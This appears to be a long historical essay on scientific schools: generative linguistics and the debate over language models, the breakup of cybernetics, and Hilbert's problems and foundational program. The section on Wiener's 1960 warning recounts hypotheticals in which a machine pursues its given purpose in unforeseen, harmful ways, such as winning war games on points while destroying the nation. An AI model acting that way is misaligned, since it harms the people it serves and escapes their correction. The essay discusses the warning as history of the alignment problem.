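MIT, where Chomsky taught, admitted its first doctoral students in linguistics in 1961. American universities were expanding and opening linguistics departments, many of which hired MIT's graduates. Robert Lees, an energetic ally of Chomsky, reviewed *Syntactic Structures* enthusiastically and, according to Young and Weimer, went to most of the conferences in Chomsky's place. Young and Weimer cite the historians John Goldsmith and Geoffrey Huck, who counted at least 48 MIT students who published within Chomsky's program. They also say the department expected its students to produce research that supported him.

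The first serious revolt against Chomsky came from people close to him. In his 1965 theory, syntactic rules build a "deep structure" for each sentence. Transformations turn the deep structure into the form people speak, and separate rules give it its meaning. George Lakoff, James McCawley, Paul Postal and John Ross came to think that the deepest level was the meaning itself. McCawley, for example, derived "kill" from something like "cause to become not alive". This approach, called generative semantics, removed the boundary between syntax and meaning, which Chomsky considered essential.

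The rebels gained ground after Chomsky left for a sabbatical at Berkeley in 1966. Ross remembered the years before his departure as Chomsky's "one man show". By 1971 a sympathetic observer thought Chomsky was in the minority, though he added that both sides were arguing on terms Chomsky had set.

Chomsky replied that his opponents' theories were mostly his own in different notation. His allies also had counterexamples. For example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that one man can cause another to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but cannot kill him on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. If "kill" came from "cause to die", both descriptions should be acceptable.

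Generative semantics had broken up by the late 1970s. Its leaders worked at different universities and had only about five contributing students between them, by a count Young and Weimer cite. The counterexamples seriously damaged the theory, but a group with 48 students might have repaired it, as Chomsky's group repaired its own theory several times. The study of meaning recovered under other leaders. Barbara Partee, an early graduate of MIT's linguistics program, helped found a successful approach to meaning based on the work of the logician Richard Montague.

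Chomsky also replaced his own theories. By 1981 he described universal grammar as fixed principles plus switches that a child sets by listening, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. In the 1990s he dropped deep structure. In 2002 he and two biologists suggested that the uniquely human part of language might be only recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind.

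Young and Weimer see these changes as retreats from counterexamples, especially from languages outside Europe. In Lakatos's terms, Chomsky kept revising the protective belt to save the core claim that people have an innate capacity specific to language. Some revisions did simplify the theory, but they have made the claim harder to test. When the linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no clauses inside clauses, Chomsky's defenders answered that people may have an ability that not every language uses. That answer is reasonable, but it means that a survey of languages could hardly count against an innate capacity for recursion.

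### Testing the green ideas

By the late 1980s, engineers working on speech recognition and translation were turning to statistics, because hand-written grammars could not cope with all the exceptions in real speech and text. One of them, Fernando Pereira, tested Chomsky's example in 2000. His model sorted words into 16 hidden classes and used them to predict each word from the one before:

P(next word | current word) = sum over classes *c* of P(*c* | current word) × P(next word | *c*)

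A statistical model can assign a reasonable probability to two words that have never appeared together if similar words have appeared together. Pereira trained such a model on newspaper text, and it assigned "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed version. So Chomsky was wrong that every statistical model must treat the two sentences alike. But a model that uses only the previous word to predict the next one captures little grammar.

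Chomsky was right that being grammatical is different from being probable. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a text. Futrell and Mahowald report that the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. The grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets about 2⁻⁵⁵, about 64 times lower, because its words are rarer.

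Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". To choose correctly, a model has to match the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer "cabinet". GPT-2 picked the right verb in every test sentence with a plural subject and in 79 percent of those with a singular one. People get about 85 percent right on the same task.

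### Piantadosi's argument and the replies

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the models learn grammar from text without an innate grammar. He said they do this by using probability and by learning syntax and meaning together, both of which Chomsky had rejected. He also considered the models better scientific theories than those of generative linguists, because they make precise predictions about any sentence, while generative linguists had built nothing that could use a language.

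Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). Their main point was that children need several orders of magnitude less language than the models do, and that this was the mystery Chomsky had originally drawn attention to. They compared learning about people from language models to learning about birds from airplanes. They also argued that a theory has to explain as well as predict, and that nobody can judge whether a model matches human ability without a separate account of that ability.

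The last point is correct, and research on language models supports it, since the tests of agreement above use categories that linguists worked out. The bird comparison is weaker, because engineers and biologists both rely on aerodynamics. Futrell and Mahowald point to vision, where networks built to classify photographs turned out to process images in stages resembling those in the brains of monkeys. That is a reason to look for a similar resemblance in language, though it doesn't guarantee one.

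Futrell and Mahowald reject both Piantadosi's conclusion and the view that language models are irrelevant. They think linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know, but they dispute the assumption that a learner must be unable to consider the wrong grammars. Very large neural networks can represent an enormous range of patterns, including absurd ones, yet they often generalize better than smaller networks because their training favors simple patterns. A child could likewise have a mild preference for phrase-based rules and still be able to form others.

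### Can models learn impossible languages?

If universal grammar limits what people can learn, a linguist should be able to invent languages that nobody can learn naturally. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) quotes Chomsky making this claim in 1991. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If they are right, a model's success with English does not help explain why people speak the kinds of languages they do.

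Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in *Mission* (2024). They made several altered versions of a collection of English texts and trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each. In some versions they reversed each sentence or shuffled its words, either at random or by a fixed rule. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, so the model had to count words. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

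GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on ordinary English or the version closest to it. Randomly shuffled text was the hardest to learn, and the differences for the counting rules were small. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns best when related words are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

Critics have attacked both the comparison and the result. Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner would do worse on it, and testing a language without structure provides little evidence about universal grammar. The other changes can all be undone by rule, so a perfect predictor with unlimited text would predict these versions exactly as well as English. Any difference therefore comes from the biases of a particular learner. Kallini and colleagues wanted to measure those biases, but a difference that comes from them should shrink as models improve.

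The result has also been hard to reproduce in other languages. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the same sentences in 12 languages, about 10 million words in the English version. Within each language, the real version was easiest for the model to learn, except that a mildly shuffled Italian was about as easy as real Italian. But some scrambled English was easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) altered nine languages in six ways each, and the real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. The two studies divided the text into units differently and used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement. Ziv and colleagues point out that a method that depends on such choices would be a poor guide to human languages.

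*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching normal text.

| Change to the text | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of each sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
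| Shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

The gap shrinks with model size for the changes that can be undone, as it should for better predictors, but it does not shrink for random shuffling within either family of larger models. This supports Chomsky's claim about large models better than the GPT-2 results did. However, Jia and colleagues gave extra training to larger models that had already learned from ordinary text, so the models may have been using what they learned from ordinary English to decode the altered version.

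It is not clear that people would fail such a test either. In a 2003 experiment, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real rules of a foreign language and invented rules based on counting words. Broca's area, a brain area involved in grammar, responded differently to the two. But Futrell and Mahowald point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to 25 commentaries, that the volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

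*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), by Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, concludes that the models lack the biases that help children learn language. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a model can be informative without sharing every human bias, because its successes and failures show which biases help. They are right, but this is a more modest claim than saying that GPT-2 can tell possible languages from impossible ones. In *What can language models tell us about language?* (2026), a lecture to GLOW, a society of generative linguists, Futrell also acknowledged the conflicting results and the linguist Tim Hunter's complaint that the experiments had not isolated phrase structure. He proposed that the two sides design a fairer pair of languages together.

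### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Children hear roughly seven to ten million words a year. At the higher rate, a child would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion words, and the largest language models train on many trillions. Experiments that train models on much less text are therefore the most relevant to Chomsky's argument.

Ethan Wilcox, Futrell and Roger Levy tested such models on "islands", parts of a sentence that a question word cannot refer into. English speakers can ask "What did the librarian lose?" but not "What did the visitor leave after the librarian lost?" In 2024 they reported that models trained on about a childhood's worth of text had learned many but not all of these restrictions. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found that models failed on harder constructions, such as "the paper that Ann filed without reading", where "the paper" is the object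 of both "filed" and "reading". Futrell disputes whether these are clear failures.

Researchers have also tested Chomsky's question example directly. In 2018 they gave neural networks statements and questions that did not reveal which "is" to move, and the networks learned the wrong rule. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but trained a model to predict every word, and it learned the correct rule, which is based on phrases. This is the strongest evidence against the original argument because it shows that a learner with no built-in grammar can choose the right rule when the examples fit both rules. The data were artificial, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that children do the same.

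English may also be an easy case for language models. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bjarki Ármannsson and two colleagues test models on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the correct sentences and 0.3 percent of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. Icelandic children appear to learn the pattern from no more than 20 million words, while the models had probably seen far more.

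### Is the innateness claim refuted?

Language models refute the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples without a grammar built in, but children may still be born with one, because a child and a model could reach the same ability by different routes. Children's shortage of data is still a good reason to think they have some advantage. That advantage need not be universal grammar, since children also see what people are talking about and talk with them.

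Futrell and Mahowald argue that the burden of proof has moved to Chomsky's side. Researchers have built grammatical structure into neural networks and made them learn somewhat faster, but have not come close to a child's efficiency. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach by training models on artificial syntactic structures before training them on real text. In one of its comparisons, the models still learned an impossible language more easily than a natural one in every condition. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says universal grammar explains fast learning, although Futrell and Mahowald have no model that learns like a child either.

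### Have linguists moved, and why?

Engineers abandoned hand-written grammars decades ago, but linguists have changed their approach less. Futrell says that researchers now study language models inside linguistics departments, alongside specialists in syntax and meaning, and GLOW's invitation to him suggests that generative linguists take the work seriously. But the responses to his article with Mahowald show that linguists as a whole have not been persuaded. In one, Johan Bolhuis and three colleagues call large language models "useless for linguistics". Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt argue in *LLMs are not children* that formal theory still explains more about both human languages and how children learn them. On the other side, Gary Lupyan complains in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that linguists who judge models by their fit to generative theory are "self-serving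 and unscientific".

Engineers changed their methods mainly because the statistical systems worked better. It is harder to say why linguists are changing. Pereira answered Chomsky's example in 2000 without much effect on linguistics departments, which suggests that a good counterexample was not enough. Interest grew once the models could write fluently, but that success also brought money, jobs and students, so the timing doesn't show whether linguists were persuaded or were following the opportunities. Figures on hiring and grants might show this, but the participants in this debate don't offer any. Chomsky himself has taken little part since a stroke in 2023, and the critics of language models have continued without him.

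Much of generative linguistics has survived, even among its opponents. Programming languages have explicit grammars of the kind Chomsky helped formalize. Researchers who test language models rely on distinctions that generative linguists discovered, including those involving syntactic islands. Ross described these islands in his 1967 MIT thesis, around the time he was turning against Chomsky's theory.

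## Why cybernetics broke up after the Macy conferences

Norbert Wiener of MIT named cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its founders were as gifted as Chomsky, but they trained few successors. Chomsky's school lasted partly because MIT kept training linguists. By about 1970 most of the ideas in cybernetics had moved into other fields under other names, although nobody had shown that they were wrong.

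### Feedback and requisite variety

During the Second World War, Wiener tried to design an anti-aircraft gun that could predict where a pilot would fly. He failed, but the work convinced him that machines and animals both reach their goals through negative feedback, which means measuring how far off they are and correcting the error.

A thermostat works like this. Suppose it controls a heating and cooling unit, the target is 20 °C, and at each step the unit corrects some multiple, *g*, of the remaining error:

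new temperature = old temperature + *g* × (20 − old temperature)

| *g* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 26 | 11 | 33.5 |

With a *g* of 1.5, the room's temperature overshoots but settles. Above 2, each error is larger than the one before. A delay between measuring and correcting can have the same effect. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happens in people. He told them about patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands overshoot when they reach for a pencil and then swing back and forth. In 1943 the three published a paper explaining purposeful behavior by feedback.

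The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose the weather can push a room off its target by any whole number of degrees from −4 to +4, which makes nine possibilities, and the unit can only add three degrees, subtract three or do nothing. If it always makes the best choice, the room ends up one degree too cold, exactly right or one degree too warm. In general, if different disturbances always lead to different results under the same response:

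number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Here that is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. The unit would need nine settings to hit the target every time. Ashby's law is a theorem about counting, so no experiment could refute it, but it doesn't specify which responses an engineer should build.

### The Macy conferences

Between 1946 and 1953 the Macy Foundation paid for ten conferences on feedback in biological and social systems. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, chaired them. In 1943 he and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician who was barely twenty, had described a simplified neuron that fires when enough of its inputs fire. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both inputs do, and "or" if either is enough. Networks of such neurons can carry out any operation in logic.

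The core group of about twenty people included Wiener, Pitts, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings, the foundation's organizer opened each one by reminding the group that it needed a new language for its ideas. Mead later recalled that the group had hoped for a language precise enough to help solve human problems and abstract enough for people in different disciplines to share. An anthropologist and an engineer could then work on the same problem instead of just exchanging reports.

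They never agreed on such a language. At the second conference they tried to define "field" and "Gestalt", two terms from psychology, but put it off until the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler could come and explain them. When he came, in October 1947, McCulloch and Pitts criticized his theory for lacking evidence. Another psychologist, Molly Harrower, was so disappointed by his reception that she threatened to leave, and she had resigned by 1949. Max Delbrück, the organizer of the phage group, attended once and called the discussion "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

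The group could settle disputes that came down to arithmetic, but not disputes about words. In 1949 von Neumann sent word that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, which threatened McCulloch and Pitts's model. Pitts ended the debate by finding a mistake in the calculation. When a heated argument broke out over the meaning of "digital," the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider closed it by saying, "We will use the words as best we can," according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

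Nobody published proceedings of the first five conferences, so accounts of them rely heavily on later memories. Delbrück gave his verdict in the 1960s to the historian Steve Heims. Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), one of the two main histories, pays special attention to McCulloch and Bateson. The other, Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), follows the ideas into public life.

### Wiener's break with McCulloch

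In 1951, a few months after McCulloch moved to MIT to work with Wiener, Wiener suddenly cut off all contact with him, Pitts and two other young researchers, Jerome Lettvin and Oliver Selfridge. *Would I Had Him with Me Always* (Wilson, 2009) reports that some people blamed an intellectual disagreement and others a family matter. According to Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, his wife, Margaret, hated McCulloch's drinking and way of life, and told Wiener that the young men had seduced the couple's daughter years earlier at McCulloch's house. Wiener did not check the story. Lettvin suggested that it was a lie, though he was one of the men she accused.

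Pitts suffered most. He destroyed the doctoral thesis he had been writing with Wiener on neural networks connected in three dimensions. When McCulloch arranged for him to receive a doctorate for his published work, Pitts refused to sign the papers. He drank heavily and died alone in a boarding house in 1969, at 46.

The break between Wiener and McCulloch ended a promising collaboration at MIT. Brown (2006), reviewing Conway and Siegelman's biography *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, overstates its effect in accepting their view that it also ended cybernetics as a unified field. The group had been quarreling since 1947, and the conferences continued for two years after the break. Wiener and McCulloch might have separated anyway, since Wiener refused military money after the war and, according to *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, Swann's review of Kline's history,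 was uneasy about McCulloch's links with the government and the military.

Wiener also discouraged people who wanted to extend his work. He opposed applying it to society, which was much of what Mead and Bateson had hoped for, because he thought social scientists lacked the long runs of consistent data that his mathematics of prediction required. In 1954 he wrote a blunt letter dismissing the economic work of Herbert Simon, who soon became one of the founders of AI.

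### Posts, money and reputation

Most of the Macy group stayed in their home disciplines. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) suggests that cybernetics may never have come together as a field. A few American universities started programs in it, but these usually closed when their founders retired or died. The American Society for Cybernetics began only in 1964 and for many years had fewer than 400 members. In Mullins's terms, the field had clusters but never became a specialty.

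The Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois came closest to producing a second generation of cyberneticians. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings, founded it in 1958. Ashby joined him from England, and several of its graduates became leaders in the field. In the early 1970s the laboratory lost its government funding because of the Mansfield Amendment, which stopped the Defense Department from paying for research without a military purpose. It had closed by the time von Foerster retired in 1976. Cybernetics lost its main American center when the laboratory closed, but most of the Macy group had moved on to separate work twenty years earlier.

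Some cyberneticians blame their rivals in symbolic AI, which works by applying explicit rules to symbols. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) quotes the charge that supporters of symbolic AI gained control of national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded" cybernetics. The timing is doubtful. In 1964 American officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics, the CIA helped to start the American Society for Cybernetics, and the National Science Foundation gave the society a grant for a journal. The Illinois laboratory was productive throughout the late 1960s. AI researchers did receive far more money, but much of it came from ARPA, a new Defense Department agency, and Licklider, the official who first directed it to them, had taken part in the Macy conferences.

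Popularity hurt cybernetics too. Wiener's book was a surprise bestseller, and novelists and journalists applied the word "cybernetics" to robots and automatic factories. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, borrowed ideas from cybernetics for his self-help movement, Dianetics, and Wiener's lawyer demanded that he stop using Wiener's name. Wiener complained that the public had mistaken a serious contribution to science for science fiction. By the 1960s many scientists considered cybernetics a fad.

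They also had a better reason to lose interest. Grey Walter, a British cybernetician known for his robot tortoises, admitted that cybernetic theorems had rarely predicted a new effect or explained a mysterious one. This helps explain how the school could dissolve without being refuted. Experiments couldn't contradict its precise results, such as Ashby's law, because they were mathematics, or its broad claim that animals and machines work on the same principles, because it was too vague.

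According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Kline thinks cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and younger researchers were less sympathetic to it. Von Neumann died in 1957, Wiener in 1964 and McCulloch in 1969. Young and Weimer would expect such deaths to free a field for new work, but cybernetics had too few trained successors to do it.

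### A new name for thinking machines

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer research project on "artificial intelligence". He later wrote, in a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its emphasis on analog feedback (continuous signals rather than digital symbols) was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. He also wanted to state the goal of intelligent machines more boldly than *Automata Studies*, an earlier collection of papers, had.

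Artificial intelligence differed from cybernetics in method as well as name. McCarthy recalled that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby thought about building machines, whereas he and his colleagues came to think the key was programming computers. Simon and Newell had started on their theorem-proving program before the Dartmouth project met in 1956. Umpleby says that after that meeting, people who wanted to understand the brain separated from those who wanted useful programs.

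McCarthy could not have caused the breakup, because the last Macy conference took place two years before he chose the name "artificial intelligence". But he and his colleagues attracted students who might otherwise have joined the cyberneticians. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* describes how McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centers of AI, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. AI then developed in the new computer science departments, which gave its students degrees and jobs.

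The comparison with AI is the best evidence that cybernetics broke up mainly because it lacked departments. Like the cyberneticians, AI researchers came from several disciplines, made exaggerated promises and relied on military money. But they still had posts and doctoral students when funders lost patience in the 1970s. They also had working programs to show, so the difference was not only organizational.

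### What the heirs took

| Heir | What it took from cybernetics |
|---|---|
| Control engineering | The mathematics of feedback and stability, and Wiener's methods for predicting a signal mixed with noise |
| Information theory | The statistical treatment of messages |
| Neural networks | McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron |
| Cognitive science | The idea that minds process information |
| Family therapy | The idea that members of a family keep one another's behavior stable through feedback |
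| Management | Ashby's law, as a reason to leave many decisions to local units |

Most of these heirs had other parents too. Engineers had studied feedback long before Wiener, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, developed his version independently at Bell Laboratories. Shannon measured information by how uncertain a receiver is before a message arrives:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible messages, each with probability *p*. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time carries only about 0.47 bits per toss, so an engineer can compress a long record of such tosses to less than half its length. Shannon left out what the messages mean. Wiener wanted to explain how an organism uses information to deal with its surroundings, which is a more interesting question but has proved hard to treat exactly. Shannon's theory outlasted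 cybernetics mainly because engineers could apply his equations without accepting any philosophy.

There is less evidence for the uses of cybernetics in family therapy and management. Bateson and his colleagues in Palo Alto encouraged therapists to treat whole families, and many still do, but later research did not support their theory that contradictory messages from parents cause schizophrenia. The British management theorist Stafford Beer used Ashby's law to argue that a head office cannot have as many responses as its factories have problems. He designed a system for running Chile's nationalized industries, but the 1973 coup ended the project before anyone could judge it properly.

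Of the fields that grew out of cybernetics, neural networks give the strongest reason to think the breakup did harm. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited work on neural networks much less than work on symbolic AI, but neural networks now dominate AI. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that recent progress is closer to Wiener's program than to the Dartmouth one, and proposes calling it a "Renaissance of Cybernetics". That description fits McCulloch and Pitts's work better than Wiener's, because Wiener was interested in organisms that act on their surroundings, whereas language models learned mostly from text. Even if the school had stayed united, neural networks might not have worked much sooner, because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1960.

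### Wiener's warning of 1960

Wiener's other neglected contribution was his argument, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), that building a machine does not guarantee control over it. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. A machine that learns may therefore find strategies its designers did not foresee and carry them out before anyone understands them.

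Wiener reasoned from feedback that being able to switch a machine off is not enough, because its supervisor has to notice an error before correcting it. He compared the supervisor to a patient with healthy muscles who cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its position. If a factory's machines are instructed to make as many bottles as possible, the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroys the nation. These cases led him to warn that people had better be sure of "the purpose put into the machine".

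Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal that year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. He missed Wiener's point about the bottle factory, where the machine causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner asked.

For decades, few people took up Wiener's warning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes it to explain the alignment problem, and a LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how closely it matches concerns already familiar on the forum. The poster evidently read Wiener after encountering those concerns, so his paper was probably not where most people on the forum found them.

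The breakup may have contributed to this neglect. The people who built AI had deliberately avoided Wiener, and he had few students in the field to repeat his argument. But the case that the breakup was the main cause is weak. Wiener published in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, and a leading AI researcher answered him within months. Even the cyberneticians who stayed together in Illinois focused on self-organizing systems, and later on the role of the observer in science, rather than on this problem.

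Other people had begun to worry about computers by then. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) describes a group on computers and society that American computer scientists had formed by 1969. It also describes a 1968 essay in which the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how individuals could stay free of "anonymous powers" in a computerized world. He soon became the founding director of a German research institute on life in a scientific and technical world. Warnings about computers therefore had an audience, but the learning machines of the time played checkers, which probably explains the neglect better than the breakup of cybernetics does.

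## Hilbert's problem list and his program for the foundations of mathematics

In 1900 David Hilbert, who taught at Göttingen in Germany, published a list of 23 unsolved problems that mathematicians are still working through. He separately set out a program for the foundations of mathematics. Kurt Gödel, then a young logician, proved in 1931 that the program could not reach its main goal, but the attempt led to the theory of computation. The program differed in this from cybernetics, which broke up although nobody had refuted it.

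### How Hilbert chose the 23 problems

Hilbert was due to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in August 1900. He considered replying to a lecture on mathematics and physics by Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician. His friend Hermann Minkowski advised him to name the problems of the new century instead, because people might still talk about such a speech decades later. Hilbert had time to present only ten problems and published all 23 afterwards. A century later, a historian found in his notes a twenty-fourth problem that he had left out, on how to find the simplest proof of a theorem.

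Hilbert thought a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person one meets in the street, and difficult without being hopeless. He also counted a proof of impossibility as a solution, and was convinced that every mathematical problem has a solution of one kind or the other.

Hilbert's list shows founder effects in that many of the problems came out of his own research. He had just published a set of axioms for geometry, and in problems 2 and 6 he asked for similar work on arithmetic and physics. Several others continue his work in algebra and number theory. He gave little space to topology, which Poincaré was then developing and which became one of the main subjects of twentieth-century mathematics.

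The third problem, among the most precise, was whether any two flat-sided solids of equal volume can be cut into the same finite set of flat-sided pieces. Hilbert's student Max Dehn showed in 1900 that the answer is no. He found a quantity, calculated from a solid's edge lengths and the angles between its faces, that stays the same however the solid is cut and reassembled. It is zero for a cube but not for a regular tetrahedron, so cutting and reassembling one can never produce the other.

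At the other extreme, in the twenty-third problem Hilbert called only for further development of the calculus of variations, the study of curves or surfaces that minimize some quantity. He admitted that the problem was general and said he included it because the subject deserved more attention.

Hilbert could state a problem precisely and still misjudge its difficulty. The mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel remembered a lecture from around 1920 in which Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians had proved the result about 2^√2, part of his seventh problem, by 1934. They proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, when the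 Riemann hypothesis was still open.

### Where the problems stand

| Status at the end of 2026 | Problems |
|---|---|
| Settled | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 |
| Settled in part, or only on some readings | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 13, 15 |
| Open, with partial results | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 |
| Too vague to settle | 4, 23 |

Mathematicians would sort a few of these differently, since the answer often depends on how one reads Hilbert's wording.

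The first problem is precise, but mathematicians still disagree about whether it has been settled. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, even though both are infinite, and he conjectured that no set has a size in between. Kurt Gödel proved in the late 1930s that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute this conjecture, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Some mathematicians consider the matter closed, while others are looking for new axioms that would decide it.

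In the tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, and he evidently expected mathematicians to find one. For example, *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2, while *x*² − 2*y*² = 3 has none. A computer can try one pair of numbers after another and will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there isn't, it will search forever, and nobody can tell from watching it that it will never stop. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no general procedure exists. They showed how to turn any computer program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can predict whether a program will stop for all programs.

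The sixth problem is to find axioms for the parts of physics that already use mathematics. Hilbert later named two specific tasks. The first was to find axioms for probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov did in 1933. The second was to work out "the limiting processes" that lead from atoms to the laws of continuous matter, such as the equations for a flowing fluid.

In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) derived fluid equations in two stages, starting from Newton's laws for many hard spheres that collide like billiard balls.

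1. They let the number of spheres grow and the diameter shrink, while keeping the rate of collisions fixed. In this limit the spheres follow Boltzmann's equation, which describes how many particles are at each place with each velocity.
2. They then let the collision rate grow without limit, and the standard equations of fluid mechanics follow from Boltzmann's.

Other mathematicians already understood the second stage fairly well. Oscar Lanford had succeeded with the first in 1975, but only for very short times, and the second stage requires Boltzmann's equation to hold for longer and longer times as the collision rate rises. Deng and his colleagues proved that the equation holds for as long as it has a well-behaved solution. Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026* (2026) reports that Deng won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, for this line of work.

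Their method requires a very thin gas. In three dimensions, halving the diameter of the spheres means using four times as many. Each then has an eighth of its former volume, so together they take up half as much space, and in the limit they take up none. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the result is about a rescaled gas instead of a true fluid, and that the problem remains open for denser matter. The objection is fair, though Hilbert had mentioned Boltzmann's work, which was about gases, as the place to start. Deng and colleagues claim only to have resolved the part of the problem that involves deriving the fluid equations from Newton's laws by way of Boltzmann's kinetic theory.

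The eighth problem is about prime numbers, and its best-known part is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

after extending it to complex numbers, where the sum itself does not always make sense. He conjectured that, apart from a known set of exceptions, ζ(*s*) is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If so, a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. The formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million and the true number is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at that point is less than 550, and in general that it grows little faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

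On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge also proved the same statement for a wider family of functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Hilbert's eighth problem also includes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, both of which are still open.

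### The formalist program

Hilbert's second problem was to prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. It became more urgent in 1901, when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the idea that any property defines a set. That idea allows a set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it did not. Mathematicians repaired set theory with more careful axioms, but nobody could be sure that these were free of contradictions.

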